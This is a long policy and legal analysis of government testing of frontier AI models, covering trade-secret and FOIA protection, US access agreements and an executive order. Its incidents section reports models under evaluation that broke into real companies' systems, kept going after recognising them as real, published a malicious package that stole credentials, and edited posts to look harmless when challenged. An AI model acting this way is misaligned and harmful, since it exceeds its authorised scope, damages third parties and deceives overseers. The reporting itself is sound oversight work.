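In the closest documented case, which involves a supplier, a Discord group got into Claude Mythos Preview with a contractor's help. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, which relies on Bloomberg, explains that the group could guess the model's address because data stolen from Mercor had revealed the naming patterns Anthropic used for earlier models. The hackers who stole that data had exploited a compromised open-source tool called LiteLLM.

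The group reportedly asked the model for harmless things, such as simple websites, to avoid Anthropic's notice. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, the group had used the model continuously since its release and still had access when Bloomberg published its account. Tom's Hardware reported that the breach may also have exposed other Anthropic models.

Anthropic said it had detected no breach beyond the supplier's environment and no compromise of its own systems (CBS News, *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*). The company does not appear to have published the outcome of its investigation.

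CBS News describes such suppliers as companies that help Anthropic develop its models, and no report calls this one an evaluator. The case is still relevant because the same method would work against evaluators. It required a guessable address and one person with legitimate access to a neighbouring system, and the users deliberately kept their activity unremarkable.

### When the model under test does the damage

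A person causes the harm in all these cases, but in 2026 several developers and evaluators discovered that the model itself could cause it while trying to pass the test.

The first case to become public was the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, which were looking for answers to a benchmark. *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* (Monroy, 2026) makes clear that this happened during an internal evaluation, so it is not a case against outside evaluators. But it prompted Anthropic to search its own records, and what it found did involve an outside partner.

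Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. All six runs used test environments from Irregular, a private evaluation partner of Anthropic. Anthropic's instructions told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were connected because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

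In the first incident, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's web domain. Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach the fictional target and attacked the real domain in four runs. It extracted passwords and other credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In each run, the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but that did not make it stop.

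In the second, Mythos 5 wrote a malicious software package and published it on PyPI, the public registry for the Python programming language. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that routinely scans new packages. Code hidden in the package sent the company's credentials back to the model, which used them to gain further access.

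In the third incident, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after identifying the target as real. Anthropic sees this as a hopeful sign that newer models behave better, but admits that three incidents are too few to establish that.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's first search had missed a batch of transcripts. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The same partner had built the environments in all four cases.

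By its own account, Anthropic lost no secrets in the three incidents it first described. The test machines had no access to its sensitive systems or to customer data. But it did stop all its cyber evaluations for a time, and it had to tell three organisations that its model had broken into their computers. Two of them had not noticed, so the absence of reported thefts may not mean that none have happened.

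Of these incidents, only UK AISI's, in July 2026, happened during a government body's own tests. The institute had left the internet connection open so that the agents could download tools and the test would resemble a real attack. UK AISI's *Incident Report* says the incident was therefore not an escape from a sandbox, the sealed environment that separates a test from other systems. The agents also did not attack the institute's own systems.

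The exercise compared two simulated networks, using seven models in 122 runs. Mythos 5 took unauthorised action in 9 of its 43 runs (about 21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of its 35. The other five models took no unauthorised action in the remaining 44 runs.

These figures do not measure how often Mythos 5 misbehaves. Most of the actions came from one long sequence by a single agent. Later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so the runs were not independent. In some runs, the institute had set the task up wrongly, so the agent concluded that it could succeed only by going beyond the exercise. But agents sometimes went beyond the exercise even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

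The agent that tried to plant malicious code in an open-source project also sent people files and messages intended to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The agents' unauthorised activity began on 25 July, but nobody was watching the evaluation as it happened. UK AISI noticed only because the agent's use of Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, set off a general security alarm on the morning of 28 July. Staff ended every run within an hour of the alarm.

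The institute reports no loss of developers' secrets, but acknowledges that in several cases only an alert human prevented something worse. The episode harmed mainly the reputations of Anthropic and OpenAI, because the institute named their models in its report, although it had chosen the settings that made the behaviour possible. A victim with real losses might also ask whether to sue the developer that made the model or the government that ran it.

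UK AISI has since decided that its testers must justify internet access each time, and it is adding monitoring that can block an agent during a run. But a model tested without internet access may look less dangerous than it would be in the hands of real attackers, who can use the internet.

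## What does the law protect once a secret is in government hands?

American, European and British law all let a developer share a secret with a government without giving up legal protection for it. But they protect what the developer hands over better than what the evaluators discover themselves, and many of the remedies come only after the secret has been disclosed.

### What counts as a trade secret

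Under section 1839 of title 18 of the United States Code, *Definitions* (2021), any kind of business, scientific or technical information, including designs, methods and code, can be a trade secret. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. It must also have economic value because others who could profit from it don't generally know it and can't readily discover it by proper means.

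A model's weights easily pass this test if the developer guards them well, and know-how can pass it too. The definition in *Trade Secret*, a model jury instruction from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, covers facts that an employee has memorised. By the same reasoning, an evaluator who remembers how one developer filters its training data isn't free to tell another developer.

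The EU's Directive 2016/943 has much the same three-part test. The information must not be generally known or readily accessible to people who normally deal with that kind of information, it must have commercial value because it is secret, and whoever lawfully controls it must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The United Kingdom adopted this definition in 2018 and kept it after leaving the EU.

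Both definitions allow a developer to share a secret in confidence, and a confidentiality agreement is itself a reasonable measure to protect it. US law also treats it as misappropriation to disclose or use a secret received under a duty to protect it, which would make little sense if sharing ended the protection. The directive likewise makes it unlawful to break a confidentiality agreement.

A developer can still lose protection by being careless about the terms. The Department of Justice's guide to the Freedom of Information Act cites an appeals court's view that documents stop being secret if their owner lets the government release them publicly. A developer that agrees to a published report should therefore specify what the report may contain.

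These provisions define what counts as a secret, but they give a developer little power over an agency, because the chapter of US law that contains section 1839 exempts "otherwise lawful" activity by government bodies. Other rules determine what officials may do with the secret.

### Officials who talk

The main US rule for officials is the Trade Secrets Act, section 1905 of title 18 of the United States Code (*Crimes and Criminal Procedure*). A federal employee who discloses a company's confidential information without legal authority faces a fine, up to a year in prison, or both, and loses their job. The act covers trade secrets and also a company's processes, operations and "style of work". It applies to what officials learn from their own examinations as well as to what a company tells them.

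The act mainly binds federal officers and employees, along with people on loan to an agency from private employers under one exchange programme. It doesn't mention contractors in general, so an agency that hires outside testers needs to bind them by contract. Prosecutors must also prove that the defendant knew that policy, regulation or law forbade the disclosure, according to the Department of Justice's *Protection Of Government Property*. The act therefore does little about carelessness, and if a hacker steals an evaluator's emails, the evaluator has probably not committed a crime under it.

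A developer also cannot sue to enforce the Trade Secrets Act. The car maker Chrysler tried to in 1975, when it sued to stop a Defense Department agency from releasing reports about the workforce at one of the company's plants. In *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court held that the act creates a crime but gives companies no right to sue under it.

The court did allow companies to ask a judge to review an agency's decision to disclose. They can do so under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions. The Trade Secrets Act then limits what the agency may decide. An agency's own rule can authorize disclosures that the Act would otherwise forbid only if Congress gave the agency power to make that rule and the agency followed the procedures Congress set.

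This helps a developer only if it hears about the release beforehand. Agencies have long consulted companies before releasing such material under the Freedom of Information Act, but an official who leaks it to a friend at a rival company gives the developer no notice.

### Requests from the public

Anyone can ask a US agency for its records under the Freedom of Information Act. Exemption 4 lets the agency withhold trade secrets, as well as privileged or confidential commercial or financial information that it obtained from a company or other person outside the federal government.

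For this purpose, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., uses a much narrower definition of a trade secret than the one in section 1839. As the Department of Justice explains, the information must be a plan, formula, process or device that someone uses to make a product. In 2001, the court held that information about the features and performance of airbags was not a trade secret, because it described the finished product and not how the manufacturer made it.

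Companies therefore rely mostly on the exemption's other category, which the Supreme Court widened in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). The Argus Leader, a newspaper, had asked how much individual shops took in food-stamp payments. The lower courts ordered the government to release the figures because it hadn't shown that releasing them would cause the shops "substantial competitive harm", a test that dated from 1974.

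The Supreme Court found no such test in the statute and reversed the decision. The Department of Justice's *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media* (2019) quotes the Court's holding that commercial information is confidential "at least" where its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy.

The court left open whether the assurance is necessary. The Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling* advises agencies to look for one anyway, but says it can be implied, for instance by a long record of protecting similar material. Under the department's *Step-by-Step Guide for Determining if Commercial or Financial Information*, information still counts as confidential if the agency gave no assurance and no indication that it would publish. *Multiple Post-Argus Decisions Hold No “Assurance of Confidentiality”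 Required* (Wolff, McCarthy and Sterling, 2021) reported that several courts had held by August 2021 that no assurance was required.

The 2019 ruling changed little for voluntary testing. Since 1992, the appeals court in Washington had protected commercial information that a company volunteered, as long as the company didn't customarily make it public. A developer that shares a model with CAISI under a voluntary agreement would have a good claim to protection under either rule.

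Three justices thought the majority had gone too far. Justice Stephen Breyer argued that a company should also have to show genuine harm to its business, because a law for examining dealings between government and business "should not be unavailable whenever government and business wish it so". His concern applies well to frontier testing, where the agency and the developer may both prefer not to disclose an awkward result.

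Another part of the act partly addresses his concern by letting an agency withhold information only if it can foresee harm from releasing it. Courts disagree about what counts as harm under Exemption 4. The federal appeals court in New York looks for commercial or financial harm to the company, while a district court in northern California reasoned that the loss of secrecy is itself the harm.

Exemption 4 also permits an agency to withhold information but doesn't require it to, as the Supreme Court held in the Chrysler case. Any such requirement comes from the Trade Secrets Act, which the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., long read as forbidding the release of everything the exemption covers. Now that the Supreme Court has widened the exemption, the Act may no longer cover all of it, and another appeals court declined to settle the question in 2022. If the Act is narrower, an agency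 could choose to release some of what a developer told it in confidence.

### What evaluators find out for themselves

Exemption 4 fits evaluations awkwardly because it covers only information that the agency obtained from someone else. Evaluators produce much of theirs.

A court in New York faced a similar problem in 1969, when a consumer group asked for the government's test results on hearing aids. The manufacturers had supplied the devices, but government staff had tested them with government equipment. The court held that the exemption did not apply because the results did not come from a "person". CAISI does something close to this when it tests AI models.

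Later rulings give developers some grounds to argue that the exemption can cover material the government produces itself. In 2004, another appeals court applied it to inspectors' own observations of the weight, colour and moisture of raisins during visits to a plant. In a case that ended in 2023, courts let the aviation regulator withhold its comments on an aircraft maker's submissions, partly because readers could have deduced the company's information from the comments. But in 1999 a court refused to protect a government audit that did more than summarise what outsiders had supplied.

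The developer's claim is therefore stronger the more an evaluator's finding depends on the developer's documents. A finding that comes only from prompting the model looks more like the hearing-aid tests.

Congress has provided a way round this for one type of contract, the cooperative research and development agreement, which a federal laboratory can sign with a company under section 3710a of title 15. The laboratory must not disclose trade secrets or confidential commercial information that it obtains from the company. For up to five years, it may also protect results of the joint work that would have been confidential if the company had supplied them, including by exempting them from the Freedom of Information Act.

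Five years is longer than the commercial life of most frontier models, so this protection would cover the period that matters most to a developer. But the protection for results is optional, and it applies only if the parties made their agreement under that law. A developer that signs a looser memorandum with the same agency for the same tests may not get it.

### When the government must pay

The US government can sometimes lawfully use or publish a trade secret, in which case the developer's main question is whether the government must pay for it. The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), which concerned pesticides. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on safety data that it submitted to the Environmental Protection Agency to sell its products. Congress then let the agency publish much of this data and use it when judging competitors' applications.

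The court agreed that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take private property without just compensation. Whether the agency had taken Monsanto's property depended on what the law had promised when the company submitted each set of data:

- Before October 1972, the pesticide law promised nothing about this data, so Monsanto had no reasonable basis for expecting secrecy.
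- From then until the end of September 1978, the law let companies mark data as trade secrets and guaranteed their confidentiality. Disclosing or using that data in breach of the guarantee could be a taking.
- From October 1978, the law set out in advance what the agency could use and publish. A company that submitted data on those terms, in return for permission to sell, could not complain.

The Trade Secrets Act did not fill the gap in the early period. The court held that the Act punishes unauthorised disclosure but doesn't guarantee confidentiality, and that it gives no assurance against the government's internal use of the data. This is a serious limitation for a developer whose evaluator is part of the same government as agencies that use AI models or test its rivals' models. A confidentiality agreement that forbids disclosure but doesn't mention use has the same limitation.

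Given *Monsanto*, a developer should want an express government promise that covers both use and disclosure. Executive Order 14409 calls for requirements on confidentiality, use and nondisclosure but, as Mondaq noted, left the safeguards for model weights and trade secrets to be settled during implementation.

Even a company with such a promise may get only money. The court overturned an order that had stopped the agency from applying the law, because Monsanto could claim compensation afterwards. The ruling also concerned disclosures that Congress had authorised, so it less clearly helps a developer if a rogue official sells its secrets.

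### European and British rules

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission (including its AI Office), national authorities and everyone else involved in applying the act to keep the information they obtain in their work confidential. This duty is meant to protect trade secrets and source code, as well as public and national security.

Unlike the US rules on disclosure, Article 78 restricts what an authority may collect. Authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary for assessing risks and exercising their powers. They must protect it with adequate cybersecurity and delete it once they no longer need it. A developer could use the "strictly necessary" limit to challenge a request for, say, its complete training records when a summary would answer the question, although the phrase leaves room for argument.

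The protection does not apply in the cases listed in Article 5 of the trade secrets directive, such as when a whistleblower reveals wrongdoing to protect the public interest. The Commission may also pass confidential information to regulators outside the EU with which it has an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality.

People can request the Commission's documents under a separate law, Regulation 1049/2001. The Commission must refuse if disclosure would undermine a company's commercial interests, unless an overriding public interest favours disclosure. It must also refuse if disclosure would undermine public security, whatever the public interest in disclosure.

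UK AISI is part of a government department, so the Freedom of Information Act 2000 applies to it. Section 41 exempts information the department obtained from someone else if that party could sue for breach of confidence over its release. Like Exemption 4, this applies more clearly to a developer's documents than to the institute's own results.

Section 43 of the UK's Freedom of Information Act exempts trade secrets and information whose release would be likely to harm anyone's commercial interests. But a department may rely on it only if the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in disclosure. The same test applies to section 24, on national security, but not to section 23, which exempts information that comes from or relates to intelligence agencies such as GCHQ.

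### One report, three kinds of information

Suppose that someone asks for a report that government evaluators wrote on an unreleased model. The report gives the model's width, which the developer supplied in confidence. Carlini and colleagues extracted this architectural detail from older models. The report also describes a style of request that the evaluators discovered could get past the biology filter, and records that the model completed 40% of a set of hacking exercises.

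| Item | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width of the model, supplied by the developer | Exemption 4 allows refusal, and the Trade Secrets Act probably requires it | Article 78 protects it as a trade secret | Sections 41 and 43 |
| Weakness in the filter, found by the evaluators | Exemption 4 is uncertain; a research agreement can protect it for up to five years | Article 78, for both commercial and security reasons | Sections 24 and 43, with a balancing test |
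| Score on the hacking exercises, measured by the evaluators | Little protection without a research agreement | Commercial interests, unless an overriding public interest favours release | Section 43, with a balancing test |

The width is the easiest item because the developer keeps it private, supplied it under a promise, and makes its product from a design that includes it. If the evaluators had instead worked it out from token probabilities, the developer would have to argue that its information was still the true source, as in the raisin case.

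The filter weakness is the most dangerous item, yet its protection in the United States is uncertain. None of the nine exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act covers information simply because it is dangerous. If the evaluators found the weakness with the help of the developer's filter documents, Exemption 4 may well apply. If they found it by prompting alone, the hearing-aid case weighs against applying that exemption.

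If the finding meets the legal criteria for national security information, officials could also classify it and withhold it under Exemption 1. CAISI's mandate, however, is for unclassified evaluations.

The Trade Secrets Act covers what officials learn through an examination, so an evaluator who leaked the weakness to a friend could be committing a crime. Yet if the finding falls outside Exemption 4 and no other exemption applies, the agency would have to release it to anyone who asked. According to a 1975 congressional report, the Trade Secrets Act would not prevent such a release, because the Freedom of Information Act authorises it. A developer would be unwise to assume that nobody will request the finding before it has fixed the filter.

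The score has the weakest claim to secrecy. A score resembles the performance of an airbag, and the government produced it. A low or alarming score could embarrass the developer, but a district court in Washington held in 2013 that possible damage to a company's reputation doesn't make information commercial. Developers also publish many such scores when they release a model, so it is hard to argue that they customarily keep such scores private.

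The developer's case for secrecy is stronger before release, when competitors could learn from a score how far ahead the developer is. In Britain and the EU, that could justify delaying disclosure. After release, the public interest in knowing what a model can do would count heavily against secrecy.

All three systems generally require officials to remove the protected parts of the report and release the rest, so a reader might receive the score with the width and the filter weakness blacked out.

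### Remedies that come too late

A developer can object that most of this law applies after the damage is done. Once competitors generally know a secret, it no longer qualifies as a trade secret, and no conviction or payment can make it secret again. Compensation is also hard to calculate. Monsanto could at least cite what its data had cost, but a court would struggle to value a training method that several rivals had already adopted and improved.

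The objection is weakest for planned releases. A developer that receives notice can go to court before the release, as Chrysler did, and the documents stay private while the judge considers the case. A court can sometimes act even after an accidental release. In 1993, a federal court in Oregon temporarily barred someone from passing on a secret chemical formula that an agency had released to them. Such an order can work when one known person has the secret, but not when it is on the internet.

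Defenders of government access argue that the threat of punishment prevents most of the harm from leaks and thefts. An official who leaks a secret risks prison and the loss of their career. The one-year maximum sentence for disclosure is light when the secret is worth billions, but under US law stealing a trade secret carries up to ten years if done for someone else's economic benefit and up to fifteen if done to benefit a foreign government. An agency that relies on voluntary access also has its own reason to make sure its staff keep secrets, because developers could stop cooperating after a single bad leak. The AI Office has less of this incentive because it has legal powers.

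Contract terms can also deter conduct that the Trade Secrets Act does not cover. They can bind outside testers and forbid the agency to use what it learns for other purposes. They can also require prompt notice of a breach, or bar an evaluator who has seen one developer's methods from testing a rival's model for some months.

All of this deters people who expect to be caught and have something to lose, including most civil servants. It does little to prevent honest mistakes, and less to stop a foreign intelligence service from breaking into the agency's network. Article 78's duties to collect little information, guard it well and delete it early offer more protection against both, and an American developer can write the same duties into its agreement.

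## On what terms do American developers share models with their own government?

No federal law requires an American developer to let the government test a frontier model, so what evaluators receive, and much of the protection for the developer's secrets, depends on what the two sides have agreed. Federal evaluators get access through agreements that CAISI has signed with individual companies since 2024 and through a framework that several agencies drew up in 2026 under Executive Order 14409. Six companies also signed an accord with the White House in September 2026, but it provides for audits by outsiders whom the companies hire.

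### The agreements with CAISI

CAISI signed its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute. Each was a memorandum of understanding under which the institute would receive the company's major new models before and after public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The two sides would also study how to measure and reduce risks. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

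Both agreements survived the change of administration, but by May 2026 CAISI had renegotiated them to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and President Trump's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson said in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) that the agreements are "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs". In its public announcement, CAISI doesn't say which terms changed, but it describes the work with a different emphasis. In 2024 the institute presented the work as a way to make AI safe and trustworthy, and by 2026 the aims included a clear government understanding of "the state of international AI competition".

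In May 2026, CAISI announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios noted that a day earlier, news outlets had reported that the administration was considering pre-clearance of new models. A developer that feared compulsory clearance had a reason to show that voluntary testing works, though the timing doesn't prove that this motivated the companies.

CAISI has described the working arrangements only in outline. Participating evaluators from other agencies give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts that CAISI convenes from across the government. The agreements also support testing in classified environments.

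Classified testing lets specialists try a model on problems they couldn't describe to its developer, such as the weaknesses of a particular military network. If the developer's servers aren't cleared for such work, the agency may need a copy of the weights on its own network, where thieves could also target them. The announcement doesn't specify whether agencies will hold such copies. CAISI's mandate is unclassified, so staff from other agencies presumably do the classified testing, which means more officials learn the developer's secrets.

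Anthropic and OpenAI have memoranda of understanding with the government. None of the announcements of developers' agreements mentions a cooperative research and development agreement, which can keep evaluators' own findings confidential. The announcements also mention no minimum testing time and no penalty for a developer that stops cooperating.

### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. Its third section gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA (the civilian cyber defence agency) 60 days to create a test for dangerous models and a framework through which developers could share them. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, has a lesser role because the three agencies need only consult its secretary, who acts through NIST's director.

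Clause (a) calls for a classified process to measure models' cyber capabilities and set the threshold for a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models meet the threshold, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. Officials may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". A developer can't look up the threshold while planning a release, so it may not know whether its model is covered until it asks.

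The order's threshold is based only on a model's hacking ability. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at cyberattacks would fall outside the order, and the government would have to rely on CAISI's agreements to examine it.

Clause (b) describes the voluntary framework in three parts. Under the first, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development counts as covered, so the process starts with the developer. The order lets the NSA's director classify a model but gives him no power to obtain one.

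Under the second part of the order, developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners", meaning selected organisations that get early access to strengthen their defences. The 30 days are counted back from that release, not from public release as press reports often say, so the public might wait considerably longer. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that offered only two days would still comply with the order.

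The order doesn't specify what "access" means. It could be an account on the developer's servers or a copy of the weights, with the safeguards on or off. The order also doesn't name the agency that will do the testing.

In return, the government must apply "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. These requirements address most of the risks a developer takes by sharing a model. The limits on use are especially valuable because the Trade Secrets Act doesn't provide them. Section 2 of the same order tells officials to help agencies, local authorities and operators of critical infrastructure get covered models where appropriate, which suggests the government expects to use and distribute some of the models it assesses.

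But the order leaves "appropriate" undefined, and its final section states that it creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. If an agency leaks a developer's secrets, the developer can't sue under the order, so it needs the same promises in a contract.

The third part of clause (b) lets the government and the developer choose the trusted partners together, and their choice has commercial consequences.

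Clause (c) rules out reading section 3 as authority for a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. The government could still block a model on other legal grounds, because the clause doesn't bind Congress and the order doesn't change agencies' existing legal powers, including those over exports. That same month, the administration used export controls to make Anthropic suspend its most advanced models.

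### From 90 days to 30

Trump had planned to sign an earlier version on 21 May. He called off the signing, saying he disliked "certain aspects" of the draft, according to *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026). Calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders had reportedly changed his mind.

The draft allowed the government up to 90 days with a covered model. Some industry officials had pushed for 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a comparison of the two versions by the lobbying firm BGR. While the draft was circulating, ITPro's *Trump wants AI models 90 days before they go public* warned that developers could be "forced" to hand over their models. But BGR's comparison and LaCasse's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*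 both describe the 90-day window as voluntary too.

Little else changed. Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR and former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, called the shorter window "a minor win for the tech industry" and the signed order "practically the same document". He thought Sacks had won the dispute over the delay but lost the larger one.

The number of days matters a good deal to evaluators, though. Thirty calendar days contain about 21 working days, just over the minimum of 20 that Charnock and colleagues recommend for every level of access. Fourteen days contain only ten. More computing power can make up for some of the difference. A team can finish 3,000 hour-long cyber exercises in 30 days by running four or five at a time around the clock, or in 14 days by running nine at a time. The team can't speed up the design of new tests in the same way, and 90 days would have left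 far more time for that.

During those extra days, the developer earns nothing from a finished model that it can't sell, and a rival may release a better one. The administration shared this concern. It withdrew the draft amid fears for American competitiveness, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*.

### The unpublished framework

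A White House official confirmed that the agencies had finished the framework on time, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The official announced a meeting with companies on 4 August but did not describe the framework's contents. Constantin's (2026) *The White House says its AI framework is done* reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. Everyone else has had to rely on leaks and a lawsuit for information about the terms.

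The leaks come from three unnamed people who spoke to Axios. The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026) says that the framework covers only closed models, that the government reviews them in secure environments, and that the developer's own employees face limits on using a new model during the 30 days. These details are provisional because The Blaze is a partisan outlet relaying Axios's anonymous sources. If true, the limit on employees would hinder developers' research, because they use their newest models in it.

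An exemption for open models would also be odd on security grounds, since their developers can't withdraw them once people have downloaded the weights.

Reports conflict on whether the framework itself is classified. Constantin reported that officials had classified the benchmarks and thresholds but not the framework, while The Blaze described all of it as classified. The government's later position in court fits The Blaze's account better.

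Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and then sued. On 30 October the government replied that it had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and would release none. *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), by the small news site Bot Mutiny, is based on the letter that Protect Democracy posted. It lists a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" dated 31 July. The government withheld the framework partly under Exemption 1, which covers classified information, and also cited a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information and the privilege for internal deliberations. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these claims as of early November.

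The list of withheld records also includes messages to developers, the earliest from 25 June, that identify partners cleared to use a covered model before release. Officials were therefore running part of the process more than a month before they finished its rules.

Outsiders can't tell whether the seven pages contain the promises on use and confidentiality that the order calls for, or which companies have taken part. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or disclose participation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Sam Altman volunteered that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model and found the review "productive". In August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" models but did not name the participating companies (DiMolfetta 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

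The developers that reviewed the draft know more about the terms than the public does. Conner (2026) asks in *The Many Open Questions* how many others have seen the final text and which models it covers.

### The September accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". As NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) sets out, it asks each company for four things:

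- Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry.
- An internal team that makes sure the controls work.
- An independent external auditor that assesses them.
- An independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

None of these gives a government evaluator access to anything. The accord's signatories also differ from the companies that had agreements with CAISI. Microsoft had a CAISI agreement but did not sign the accord, while Meta and Nvidia signed it but were not among the five companies with CAISI agreements in May.

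Trump called the accord "morally binding". NDTV Profit noted that it contains no penalties and doesn't specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes the text as saying that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

The signatories met the administration's AI task force on 3 December and agreed on dates, which Reuters took from a White House statement:

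- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put the controls in place. These should include monitoring to ensure that models don't get into computer systems in unexpected ways.
- By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for the controls. It "will aim" to have its board committee meet by then to review compliance.

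The dates make it easier to see whether a company has kept its word, although the accord is still "nonbinding", according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The auditors may arrive a month before there are minimum standards to audit against. The companies will also write those standards themselves, so the value of a good audit result will depend on the quality of the standards.

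### Should access be a duty?

Voluntary access has the advantage of already being in place, and CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations without waiting for Congress to legislate. Agreements are also easier to revise than statutes, and CAISI's were drafted to allow a quick response to advances in AI.

Defenders of the voluntary system can also argue that it makes developers more candid. Developers often give CAISI models with reduced safeguards, and OpenAI switched off protections one at a time for UK AISI, all under voluntary arrangements. A company compelled by statute may have its lawyers check what the statute lists and supply nothing more. Nobody has tested this prediction in the United States, but it fits the evidence that good evaluations need the developer's help as well as its model.

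However, developers are candid only for as long as they want to be. In September a coalition of groups, including Consumer Reports and Common Cause, urged Senate leaders to make independent audits mandatory. In their letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), the groups argue that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They also accuse developers of not being fully transparent about incidents in which the developers lost control of unreleased models.

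The rules support the coalition's case. A developer that declines to take part in the framework faces no penalty, and because nobody has to disclose participation, it may also avoid embarrassment. The developer with the most to hide has the strongest reason to decline. Declining also lets a developer release its model up to 30 days sooner than a rival that cooperates, which puts the rival at a disadvantage. A duty to take part would remove that disadvantage, at least among American companies.

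Other critics think that developers already have little choice. Michelle De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, points to the export-control order that shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days and to the two-week restricted rollout of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) concludes that the process has depended on government pressure and on developers "likely calculating" that resisting would be worse for them than complying. Conner goes further and calls the result a "de facto" licensing system.

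The Anthropic episode is weaker evidence for this than it looks. CAISI had apparently tested the company's models only days before the export controls, so the government wasn't punishing a refusal to be tested, and Anthropic's cooperation didn't protect it. The episode does show that the government can halt a company's models without any law on testing, and other developers will have noticed. De Mooy's account of their reasoning is an inference, as her wording shows.

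Both criticisms may be right, but about different companies. A large developer that wants federal contracts and foreign customers has much to lose by offending the administration, while a smaller one with neither could probably ignore the framework. The government doesn't publish a record of which developers took part and which declined, so the public can't tell how common each case is.

If government pressure already has some of the effect of a law, developers have reasons to want an actual law, because pressure comes with no published criteria, no deadline and no obvious route of appeal. De Mooy accepts that reviewing such models before release is reasonable and asks for the limits that other security rules have. Export controls on encryption, for example, long used published key lengths, so a company could work out its obligations while the government kept its assessment methods secret.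 Officials could likewise publish a capability threshold for AI models and still classify the tests.

Developers also have reason to be wary of a statute that compels access but promises little confidentiality, which could leave them worse off than a well-drafted agreement. The Court in *Monsanto* gave no protection to companies that submitted data under a law that had warned them. Cooksey mentions a general fear that the present system will become mandatory, and Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises clients that the system could provide a foundation for "more substantial federal oversight".

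### Bills in Congress

The most direct proposal for compelled access is the American AI Security Act, which Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced in the House on 10 November 2026. Under the bill, as MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes it, a developer would have to give the NSA access to a covered model or a substantially modified version before releasing it, and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The agency would have 30 days for its review and could extend it by another 30.

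The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deploying the model, but it could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. This rule would protect companies from indefinite delays and give an understaffed agency a reason to recommend something quickly. The longest review would take 60 days, compared with 90 in Trump's abandoned draft.

Gottheimer argues that private testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government review. His objection applies to the White House accord, which relies on outside auditors.

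| Arrangement | Who tests | Dangers covered | Time before release | If the developer refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements | CAISI, with staff from other agencies | Cyber, biological, chemical and others | Not announced | No legal penalty announced |
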